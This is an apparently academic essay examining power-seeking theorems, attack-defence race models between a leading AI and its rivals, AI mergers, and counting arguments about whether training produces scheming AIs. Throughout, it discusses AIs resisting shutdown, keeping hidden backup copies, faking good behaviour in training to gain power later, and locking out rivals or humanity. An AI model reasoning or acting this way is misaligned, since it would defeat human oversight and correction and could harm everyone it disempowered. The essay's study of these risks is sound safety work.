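Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure, to show that capability can still matter. An early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can send it elsewhere. A better algorithm might be able to get the key in the first room or explore three more rooms and find a sword. It would stay in the first room if the key were worth more than the sword, but swapping their values would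 make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will tend to produce agents that seek power.

### Indifference about goals or about behaviour

A forecaster who knows nothing about the robot's rewards might consider each of the four places equally likely to be its favourite. The probability that it goes right is then 3/4. But he might just as naturally consider left and right equally likely. Then the cupboard has a probability of 1/2 of being the favourite, and the kitchen, library and garden have 1/6 each. So he can't be indifferent both about which place is the favourite and about which way the robot will go.

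Swapping rewards between actions can give the opposite result from swapping them between later outcomes, as Turner and Tadepalli's game shows. The player can start by moving up, down, left or right, or by jumping. Suppose every choice except moving down is fatal. If we swap rewards between the five moves, moving down is best in only a fifth of the rearrangements, so the player usually dies. If we swap rewards between the screens that could appear much later, and survival makes many more screens possible than death does, moving down is best in most rearrangements, so the player usually lives.

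Giving lockout, openness and merger a probability of one third each applies indifference to behaviour. This usually conflicts with applying indifference to final goals, as in the earlier example with twelve goals. Huemer's rule would favour starting from goals, but it doesn't determine how to divide them up.

### Rewards and what a trained system wants

The theorems are about what follows from a reward function, but a trained system might not want what its designers rewarded. Rewards determine how the training process adjusts the system. Suppose we reward a robot for reaching the library, which always has a blue door. The robot might learn to go through blue doors. If someone later painted the cupboard door blue, the robot would switch itself off, even though switching off never earned it any reward.

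Turner came to think that this seriously limits his results. In May 2023 he added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks the post gives a very unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions, though he considers the later work on retargetability more realistic.

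That later work still needs a link between rewards and goals. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the retargetability result as a tendency across possible goals rather than a fact about any particular agent. It leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable. To forecast their behaviour, we need to know which goals training tends to produce, and we can't learn that by counting rearrangements.

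### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems support fears of catastrophe, even setting aside the problem about rewards. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that many agents might pursue power without pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the more extreme claim that many agents would go that far, and he raises five objections to using the theorems to support it.

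One problem is that the theorems concern resistance to shutdown, which is different from disempowering people. An AI could prevent people from switching it off and still leave them free in every other way. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents. In his later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad adds that resistance to shutdown mainly helps explain why people couldn't stop an AI that already wanted to disempower them, not why an AI would want to.

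A defender could reply that people who can switch an AI off can stop it from carrying out its plans, so even an AI with a harmless goal might want to take that ability away from them. The AI would then have a reason to want some control over people, but something much less than lockout, such as a hidden backup copy, might protect it just as well.

Thorstad also thinks the models make AIs both wise and foolish. The AI is supposed to be capable of defeating humanity, but the models represent it with simple tools from reinforcement learning, which capture only a small part of how humans think. The retargetability theorem partly answers this objection, because it applies to decision-making of any complexity. But an AI that understood reasons for and against its actions might refuse to disempower anyone, whatever its designers rewarded. Its decisions would then not be retargetable toward disempowering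 people.

Thorstad next objects that the theorems leave out the designers, who don't hand out rewards at random. Suppose the robot's designers make the cupboard its favourite place nine times out of ten, and its preferences are random the rest of the time. The probability that it switches itself off is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/4, or 92.5%, although going right is still best under 18 of the 24 orders. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that someone has to show that this is hard, and that the theorem doesn't show it.

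He also objects that some of the dangers may be easy to fix. In the later paper he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an AI can move around in freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the AI could reach by other routes, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there.

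Suppose we replace the robot's cupboard with 97 dream rooms. If 100 different rewards are assigned in random order, the best one will be in a dream room 97% of the time. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem can either accept this result, in which case adding dream rooms is an easy solution to the danger, or say that a sophisticated AI would find all the dream rooms much the same. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer. If the robot gives every dream room the same reward, they count as one place, and it again goes right in three quarters of the orders. But then the number of final states is a poor guide to what an AI will do, and the fact that shutdown is a single state no longer shows much.

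Dreamland may not be such an easy solution, because it would have to run on a real computer. An AI that valued its life there might want to protect that computer from people before going in. Even so, the example shows that the theorem has its own partition problem, since the result depends on how finely we divide the final states.

The fifth objection is that the models leave out morality. Existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so we can't assume that a superintelligence would fail to see that disempowering humanity is wrong. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could understand this without caring about it. Thorstad recognises that possibility, but says that anyone who relies on it must argue that AIs will in fact not care.

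The later paper also questions why rearrangements should matter, since an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. Perhaps the idea is that an AI that accepts shutdown could easily have had different values. Thorstad tests this on his own values, assigning 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping her is best in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, but he is hardly more likely to have become a criminal.

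Thorstad knows much more about himself than anyone knows about a future AI, so a forecaster may have to consider a wider range of values for the AI. But that doesn't make all 24 orders equally credible. Parents try to raise children who help people, and AI companies try to train systems that do. These efforts are evidence for some orders over others, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the efforts work.

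### Newer theorems with fewer assumptions

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves similar results without assuming that the agent collects rewards over time. Its agents have preferences over a finite number of final outcomes and maximise expected utility. Their preferences are drawn at random from a distribution that stays the same when the values of any outcomes are swapped. The distribution rules out no range of values, and it gives zero probability to an agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

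The values don't have to be independent, as they do in Gallow's model. But because the swaps must leave the probabilities unchanged, the values of every pair of outcomes have to be related in the same way, so the model still can't represent an agent that values similar outcomes similarly. Adding dream rooms would cause the same problem as before.

The paper measures the power an option gives by the *lotteries* it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one option allows all the lotteries that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. This supports a tendency towards survival, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent can always shift some probability towards outcomes it prefers,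 so it chooses the option with the larger set with probability 1.

Swapping names gives a weaker result. Suppose one door gives a 1/2 chance of the kitchen, 1/3 of the library and 1/6 of the garden. A second door offers a choice of two lotteries:

| Lottery | Kitchen | Library | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| First door | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second door, choice A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second door, choice B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

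Choice A is the first door's lottery with the kitchen and library swapped, and choice B is an additional lottery. But the garden's chance is always 1/6, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers the kitchen or the library. It takes the first door if it prefers the kitchen, and the second door and then choice B if it prefers the library. A random agent is equally likely to take either door, so the additional lottery makes no difference.

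Most real choices make some outcomes easier to achieve and others harder, so neither option includes everything the other offers. The paper shows that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options, which limits how much we can predict without knowing an agent's final goals. According to the paper, predictions should be better for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

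### When lockout keeps more outcomes available

Suppose an AI can use each of three islands for either farms or solar panels, which makes eight combinations. If it locks everyone else out, it can choose any of the eight. If it leaves others free, they take two of the islands and use them in ways it can predict but not change, so it can choose between only two combinations. If it also cares whether others are free, it has ten different outcomes to compare, eight with lockout and two without, and lockout is optimal in 80% of the rearrangements of the values it assigns to them.

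Suppose that the AI could pay the others to use their islands as it likes. Openness would then offer eight combinations, as lockout does, and each option would be optimal in half of the rearrangements. If independent inventors would also discover a third use for the islands, which the AI could never find alone, openness would offer 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and lockout would be optimal in only 8 of every 35 rearrangements, or about 23%. Merger could increase or reduce the number of combinations, since a partner might bring another island but veto some uses of the first three.

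Timing can also reverse the result, as it did for Sia, because an AI that leaves others free now may not be able to lock them out later.

These examples treat other agents as fixed parts of the environment. Turner does the same when he applies his theorem to noughts and crosses and has the game reply automatically to every move. Real rivals might anticipate a lockout and resist it, so an attempt could fail.

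Suppose the AI cares only about which of three outcomes happens. If it leaves others free, it can get its favourite with a probability of 80%, and the other two have 10% each. If it tries to lock them out and succeeds, it gets its favourite for certain. If it fails, all three outcomes are equally likely. With a probability of success *p*, the chance of its favourite is

*p* + (1 − *p*)/3,

which equals 80% when *p* is 70%. Above 70%, any AI that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes does better by attempting lockout, whichever it likes best. Below 70%, any such AI does better by leaving others free. So in this case a forecaster doesn't need to know the AI's final goal, but does need to know its chance of success.

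This stops being true if the AI also cares whether others are free, because an AI that valued their freedom enough would leave them free even if lockout were certain to succeed.

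## Whether a first powerful AI excludes rivals, tolerates them or merges

Whether an AI has reason to attempt lockout can depend on its chance of success, which so far has been an invented number. In their draft *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a way to estimate that chance. They ask whether one superintelligence will shape the future (a *unipolar* outcome) or several will (a *multipolar* one).

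### A race between attack and defence

Their simplest model has two AIs, a leader and a rival that starts developing later. Both take equally long to reach the point where they pursue their own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. The leader then attacks as soon as it can, and the rival defends itself as soon as it can. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence yet, and fails against one that has. The outcome depends on three lengths of time:

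- *attack time*, which the leader needs to plan and carry out its attack
- *defence time*, which the rival needs to plan and carry out its defence
- *lag*, the time by which the rival's development trails the leader's

The leader prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the rival lags the leader by 15 days and needs 3 days to build a defence. The rival is safe on day 18, so an attack that takes the leader 30 days comes too late. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the leader wins easily. The time that both AIs take to develop makes no difference, because it delays them equally.

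Slowing attack and defence by the same proportion can save the rival. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the attack takes 100 units of time, the defence takes 50 and the rival lags by 51, so the leader wins by one unit. If scarce resources make attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 units, but the rival is ready after 75 + 51 = 126, before the attack finishes.

Nobody knows these times in advance, but a forecaster can still use the model. The leader is certain to prevail if its attack takes less time than the lag alone or the defence alone. Leaving out ties, the three times can come in six orders, and attack time is the longest in only two of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days, and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. This person's credences might be:

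| Order, longest time first | Credence | Does the leader prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |

The first four rows add up to 92%, which is a lower bound because the leader might also prevail in some of the remaining cases. Nearly all of that 92% comes from the assumption that the lag is long. Someone who expected a close race and quick defences would get a much smaller figure.

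### Equal credences for the three times

A forecaster with no idea how long any of this takes could apply the principle of indifference and assign 1/6 to each of the six orders. The leader would then prevail with probability at least 4/6, or 2/3.

The exact probability also depends on how much the times differ. Suppose they are independent and have the same exponential distribution, so the remaining wait doesn't depend on how long you have already waited. The attack comes too late only if it takes longer than the lag and the defence combined. It outlasts the lag with probability 1/2. If it does, the remaining attack time has the same distribution as before, so it outlasts the defence with probability 1/2 too. The attack therefore fails with probability 1/4, and the leader prevails with probability 3/4.

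Suppose instead that each time is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the same maximum, set to 1. An attack that takes time *x* fails if lag and defence add up to less than *x*, which has probability *x*²/2. The average of *x*² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the attack fails with probability 1/6 and the leader prevails with probability 5/6.

These probabilities are at least twice the original one third, because the rival has to make up its lag and then finish a defence, while the leader only has to finish an attack. But they still depend on arbitrary choices. If each time is between one and two months, lag and defence add up to at least two months, so the leader is certain to prevail. If we spread credence evenly over orders of magnitude, from a second to a century, the longest time is usually much longer than the other two, and the probability is only slightly above two thirds.

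The leader's probability of prevailing can also fall below 2/3. Planning an attack and carrying it out are different tasks, so we could give each its own time, with the same distribution as the lag and the defence. We would then be comparing the sum of two attack times with the sum of the lag and the defence, and the leader would prevail with probability 1/2. If we also split the defence into two such times, the probability rises to 11/16 when the times are exponentially distributed.

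Having more rivals also lowers the leader's chance of prevailing, because it has to win a separate race against each one. If the times are exponentially distributed and a single attack hits every rival at once, the leader prevails with a probability of 75% against one rival, about 63% against two and about 55% against three. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that more rivals would probably lengthen the attack too, since the leader would have to divide its resources.

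### The motive that the model takes for granted

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein restrict the model to AIs that seek power, so the 3/4 is the probability that lockout succeeds if the leader attempts it. To get the probability that lockout happens, we also need the probability of an attempt, which the model does not include. A forecaster who kept the original one third as the probability of an attempt would get 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

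Even this multiplication is correct only if the chance of success doesn't affect whether the AI tries. Suppose the AI knows in advance whether an attack would work. Half of its possible goals would lead it to attack if it knew it would succeed, and none would if it knew it would fail. It then attacks with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and every attack succeeds, so multiplying by 3/4 again would count the chance of success twice.

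The model also covers only the exclusion of other AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that disempowering humanity would be much more like a conventional war, and that lag has no natural meaning for humans.

In a second version of the model, the leader decides whether to attack. It compares the value it assigns to winning (*V*), to attacking and failing (*F*), and to leaving the rival alone (*N*). If it maximises expected utility and its probability of winning is *p*, it attacks when

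*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*,

or equivalently, as long as *V* is greater than *F*, when *p* is greater than (*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*).

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect *V* to be far above *N*, and *N* to be above *F*. They conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. But an AI's goals and circumstances can change all three values. If *V* is 100 and *F* is 0, an AI with *N* at 80 attacks only if its chance of winning is above 80%. The reasons for lockout can then be read as reasons for a lower *N*, and the reasons for openness as reasons for a higher one.

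### Protection against rivals

Suppose leaving the rival alone is worth 80 to the leader if the rival stays peaceful, and 0 if the rival grows stronger and destroys the leader. If each outcome has a 50% chance, *N* falls to 40, and the threat from the rival leads the leader to attack whenever its chance of winning is above 40%.

An AI could also protect itself by building defences and leaving the rival free. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that a leader would choose this, because they consider a failed attack roughly as good for it as a successful defence. But the leader may not know it is ahead. If another AI might be ahead, an attack is less likely to succeed, and being caught without a defence is more likely. Both make defence more attractive, as does having more rivals. An AI that fears its rivals may therefore either shut them out or leave them free, depending on what it believes about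 its position.

Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, divides AI futures into "AI monotheism", in which there is a singleton, and "AI polytheism", in which many AIs compete. Writers disagree about how large a lead the first powerful AI would need to exclude rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

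Whether a lead of months is enough depends on how fast the AIs improve. An AI three months ahead of its rival is eight times as capable if capability doubles every month, but only 19% more capable if it doubles every year. Even an eightfold lead may be too small. According to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, many problems become so much harder as they grow that extra computing power brings only logarithmic gains. An AI might then need orders of magnitude more computing power than its rivals to be sure of outpredicting them. The paper also says that a lucky, temporary advantage could still become permanent if the AI exploited it before the others caught up.

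*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives further reasons for doubt, although it is mainly about competing countries. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, which could delay the manufacture of weapons and so lengthen attack time. A country that is falling behind might sabotage the leader or strike it militarily. Current cybersecurity cannot prevent states from stealing a model, and a theft could shrink the lag to almost nothing. If attack time and defence time then had the same distribution, the leader would prevail with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4 or 5/6.

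The balance between attack and defence could also change with the amount of effort. Suppose some software has 100 flaws and an attacker finds one at random. The attack has a 1% chance of failing if the defender has repaired one flaw, and a 99% chance if the defender has repaired 99. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite cybersecurity research with a similar pattern, in which small investments favour the attacker and large ones may favour the defender. So people could make lockout less likely, without changing any AI's goals, by repairing most of the flaws in the rival's systems before the race began.

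### The price of conflict

Fighting uses up resources that both sides want. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard bargaining model of war to AIs and humans. Suppose an AI and a government dispute resources worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won, and the AI has a 60% chance of winning. On average, war leaves the AI with 60 − 10 = 50 and the government with 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do better with a peaceful division that gave the AI anything between 50 and 70.

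Goldstein nevertheless thinks war between AIs and humans is relatively likely, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and AIs and humans may analyse the same information differently. If each side believed it had a 70% chance of winning, each would demand at least 60 of the 100 available, so no division would satisfy both.

Growth in the AI's power creates another problem. Suppose everyone knows that its chance of winning will rise from 60% to 90% next year. The AI will then accept no less than 80, leaving the government at most 20. Fighting now is worth 30 to the government, so it may attack first unless the AI can credibly promise not to demand more later.

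Even a limited war requires both sides to agree on its limits. Human enemies can agree to spare cities or stay behind a border, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides may find no limit that binds them equally.

Goldstein confines his argument to AIs about as powerful as humanity. A side that is overwhelmingly stronger loses almost nothing by fighting, as when a person steps on an anthill. The prospect of losses from conflict therefore gives an AI the least reason to tolerate rivals when it is far ahead, which is also when it could most easily exclude them.

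### Trade and modest goals

Trade could make peace worthwhile for an AI even if it would lose little by fighting. Economists have long argued that one party can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything, provided each concentrates on what it is relatively good at. A common reply is that humans don't trade with ants, supposedly because ants have nothing we want and we could simply take it if they did. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this explanation is broadly wrong. An obvious alternative is that we can't make offers to ants, whereas an AI and humans could make offers to each other.

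*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* raises the harder objection that gains from trade protect only those who own themselves. It imagines a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and assigns everyone there to making wine or cloth. He still has a reason to divide the work efficiently, but whether the Portuguese benefit depends on what he wants. In ordinary trade they could refuse a bad offer and live on what they produced themselves, but under the dictator the alternative to accepting is death.

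So the value of what others produce does not by itself justify openness. An AI that could win with little loss would gain by leaving others free only if they produced or discovered more than they would under its control. If they did, and this raised *N* from 80 to 95, the AI would need a 95% chance of winning. If it could force them to produce just as much, *V* would rise too and the advantage of trading would disappear.

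An AI may also want very little. Suppose its only goal is to keep one museum's collection in good condition for fifty years, and it can do this almost equally well with or without rivals. *N* might then be 99, and the AI would attack only if its chance of winning were above 99%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose designing AIs with limited goals of this kind, or with little concern for the distant future, so that winning is worth little more to them than sharing power. A modest goal reduces the benefit of extra resources, but the museum AI could still attack if it expected a rival to destroy the museum.

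### Building a successor together

Two AIs could also end their conflict by merging. In *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the mailing list SL4, Wei Dai compares them to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each hides information. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep managers and employees working towards the owners' goals. Dai suggests that AIs could avoid that problem too by handing everything over to a joint successor that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. Each AI would only need to check the successor while they were building it, which seems much easier than proving what an existing AI's code does. Any society of AIs might therefore voluntarily merge into one.

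The weights could reflect each AI's strength. *values handshakes* quotes an example from Scott Alexander in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. If both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they can build a successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This avoids the damage of war and lets them use each resource for whatever it is best suited to make. Suppose one region could yield 100 paperclips or 40 thumbtacks, and another 40 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks. Splitting both regions equally gives each AI 50 + 20 = 70 of what it wants, while a joint successor could make 100 of each.

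Under this rule, a merger looks more like a lockout as the leader's advantage grows. If the leader's chance of winning is 99%, the rival's goal gets a weight of only 1%, and outsiders could hardly distinguish the merger from a successful lockout.

Maximising a weighted average of two AIs' utilities sometimes can't satisfy both. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI whose utility is 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another with the same preference for staples, so they can't both succeed. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. They could instead toss a coin that both trusted and build a successor devoted to the winner's goal. This would give each about an even chance, which could be better than a destructive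 war. The resulting AI would have exactly the goal of one of the originals.

Different beliefs can prevent a merger too. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each can pay a dollar to try one combination. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and the dollar would otherwise be worth 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects its guess to be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and wants to try it. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. It would expect either guess to be worth only 1.35 and would try neither, so neither AI would agree to merge.

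### Checking and keeping the agreement

Dai's proposal is simplest for AIs with explicit utility functions. An AI that learned its goals in training may have no such function to average. Two such AIs would have to agree on a compromise, train a successor to pursue it, and check what the successor had learned. They would also have to check that neither had kept a hidden copy of itself or held back resources.

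Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their model that bargaining fails. They defend this by citing two conditions under which the political scientist James Fearon thinks war can be rational. AIs may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to an agreement. If the rival gives up some of its resources in return for peace, the leader can take the resources and attack anyway, with better odds than before, so the rival has no reason to make the deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make an exception for AIs designed to tell each other the truth and keep their agreements, and concede that large gains from trade might also give the leader a reason to keep its word.

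A completed merger would solve the commitment problem, because neither AI would still exist separately to break the agreement. The main danger is during the handover, when one AI may have given up its resources before the other has. Dai mentions a trusted third party as a solution for minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal. He notes that this process may stop when only two groups are left, because no third party remains to supervise the exchange.

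None of this requires the agreement to include humans. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines used the same laws to keep peace with us as among themselves. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues in response that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws among themselves, so they wouldn't have that reason to keep the laws that protect us. It adds that an AI that lets people switch it off or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, because the merged AI couldn't both accept and refuse human control. So if developers got only some powerful AIs to accept shutdown, those AIs would be less likely to merge with the others.

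## Counting the goals that training could produce

The theorems about power-seeking shuffle an AI's goals, and the model of the race takes those goals as given. But an AI gets its goals from training, which rules out most possible goals. A *neural network*, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems, contains up to trillions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Developers usually set them by *gradient descent*, which starts from random values and repeatedly changes them slightly in whatever direction improves the network's score. If an AI's goals led to poor scores, training would soon change them. So a forecaster could count only the goals that earn high scores, and ask how many of them lead to lockout.

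However, an AI could score well in training without wanting anything its developers want. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) defines a *schemer* as an AI that understands how people are training it and performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. This resembles the fourth of Sia's five plans, which was to leave others free now and exclude them later. Scheming is the main way an AI that wanted lockout could get through training, although a schemer doesn't necessarily want lockout and might want only enough power to protect a project of its own.

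Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that an AI will scheme if developers train it with ordinary methods on long and varied real-world tasks. The estimate is for an AI that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people.

### Gold coins and restaurants

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of AI that would score highly:

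- one that wants gold coins during the episode
- one that wants something else that nearly always comes with them, such as shiny discs
- one that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and collects coins because doing so will help it get power later

The first three need fairly specific goals. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, provided good behaviour now is a useful strategy for getting it. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that score well, and other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the *strict counting argument* but doesn't rely on it.

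He doubts the step from "more" to "probably". The step works if gradient descent is equally likely to produce any individual AI on the list, but the four kinds differ in ways that could affect which one it produces. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner without knowing whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food. If Bob likes Mexican food best, he may well go to a Mexican restaurant even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for each Mexican one. If the town has 100 Chinese restaurants, ten Mexican and ten Thai, spreading credence evenly over restaurants gives an 83% probability that Bob ate Chinese food, while spreading it evenly over cuisines gives 33%.

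Counting also tends to underestimate how strongly training selects among goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million.

Carlsmith does find what he calls the *hazy counting argument* persuasive. There seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good explanation of why training would avoid it. The number of ways affects the weight, but the two aren't proportional. An AI might also behave well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility much weight, since only one peculiar goal leads to it. In Bob's case, someone who couldn't decide between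 counting restaurants and counting cuisines might average the two results and say 58%.

Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled. He even wonders whether it appeals to him partly because people around him take scheming so seriously. (Giving his four kinds of AI equal credence would also make scheming 25% likely, but he doesn't get his estimate that way. He weighs many other considerations, such as the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, which might cost it some reward.)

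### Adding four-digit numbers

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a post on their blog, AI Optimists. They point out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything except their training examples. A network that has learned a general rule must give particular answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised the examples can answer them in any way. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to generalise, so by the same reasoning training should produce networks that only memorise.

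One of their examples is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the ways to assign a sum to each problem that get the 992 training problems right, almost all get nearly every other problem wrong. One chosen at random would get about 5,000 of the other 100 million or so right. Real networks do much better, and wider networks usually generalise at least as well as narrow ones, although they can represent more of the assignments that generalise badly.

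Networks can memorise their training examples without generalising, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't produce such networks. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by the computer scientist Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would have scored 50%. Networks trained with ordinary gradient descent scored 98.5% on the same task.

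This is a good objection to the strict argument. Spreading probability evenly over assignments fails because it treats the answer to each new problem as independent of the answers the network has already learned. An even spread over the colours of unseen ravens fails for the same reason, since under it the first hundred ravens give no evidence about the colour of the next. But this is a fault in one way of counting, and it leaves open whether there is a better one.

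Belrose and Pope think the problem is the principle of indifference itself. They argue that dice and coins don't support it, because people make them specifically so that the outcomes are equally likely. The principle fails even for a die if we divide the outcomes by the angle at which it comes to rest, because a die almost never balances on a corner.

### Does a network contain a goal?

Huemer's rule, which spreads credence evenly over the possibilities that explain the others, might still justify counting goals. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, we could assign equal probabilities to its possible goals but not to its possible answers to addition problems, so the comparison with memorising would fail.

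Belrose and Pope reply that goals don't explain behaviour in this way. In some discussions of scheming, a mind has a slot that holds a goal and separate machinery that pursues whatever is in the slot. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a mind, because machinery that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for the current one. On their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people call the resulting pattern a "goal". For example, a frog snaps at flies, which are usually also small black dots. It gets fed whether it is after flies or dots, and there may be no exact fact about which it is after.

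Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit internal target might not be what the whole system pursues. A hospital program might use a language model to propose operation plans and a second model to estimate how likely each plan is to cause a lawsuit, then pick the plan with the lowest estimate. If the language model proposed vastly more plans, the program might pick one in which the staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate. Belrose and Pope think it very unlikely that the program would pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because the second model learned to score ordinary medical plans and there is no reason it would give blackmail an especially low estimate.

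Carlsmith doubts that goals explain so little. People buy plane tickets to New York because they want to go there, and their idea of being there helps cause the purchase. An AI that planned in a similar way would have goals in the sense that scheming requires. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis about an AI that had goals only in a loose sense.

The frog example also shows why this matters for forecasts about lockout. A frog that pursues flies and one that pursues black dots behave differently only in places where frogs rarely are. Similarly, an AI might leave others free because it values their freedom or because it can't yet stop them, and these motives would lead to different behavior if it could take power safely. Training may never include a real opportunity to do that, and calling the AI's motive a bundle of habits doesn't let us predict which habits will determine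 what it does in that situation.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. A figure that low needs evidence against scheming, not just the removal of an argument for it, and they briefly offer some. First, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer must change its behaviour completely when it detects subtle signs that it can escape. Second, deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which might be bad at long chains of reasoning. The second point is weaker for an AI that can write out its reasoning and build on what it has written.

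### What Bob did last week

In the discussion under the post, Carlsmith asked what should replace indifference. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer, the probability that it is a particular resident still seems to be about one in a thousand, even though nobody designed the town to make its inhabitants equally likely suspects.

Carlsmith also returns to the example of Bob, who is now choosing where to eat dinner in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian. Suppose we learn that last week Bob chose between 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. If we had counted the options, we would have guessed the cinema and been wrong. Carlsmith isn't sure that this should change our guess about dinner very much. Similarly, learning that networks don't memorise may leave us about as uncertain about scheming as we were before.

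The golf should make some difference, however. Suppose we gave equal credence to the theory that Bob picks places at random and the theory that he first picks a type of place at random. The probability of Chinese food is then about 62%. Golf had a probability of only 9% under the first theory and 33% under the second, so after the golf we should believe the second more. The probability of Chinese food then falls to about 46%, which is a noticeable drop but nowhere near enough to make Chinese food unlikely.

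The evidence is much more one-sided for neural networks. If gradient descent picked at random from all the ways of answering that fit the training data, it would almost never find a network that generalised, yet it routinely does. That theory therefore deserves no credence, and the hazy argument works only if it can use a different way of counting.

### Functions, programs and parameters

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that the argument about memorising fails, but said that it counts the wrong things. Belrose and Pope had counted *functions*, which are complete tables of which answer goes with which question. Hubinger counts programs, many of which can compute the same function.

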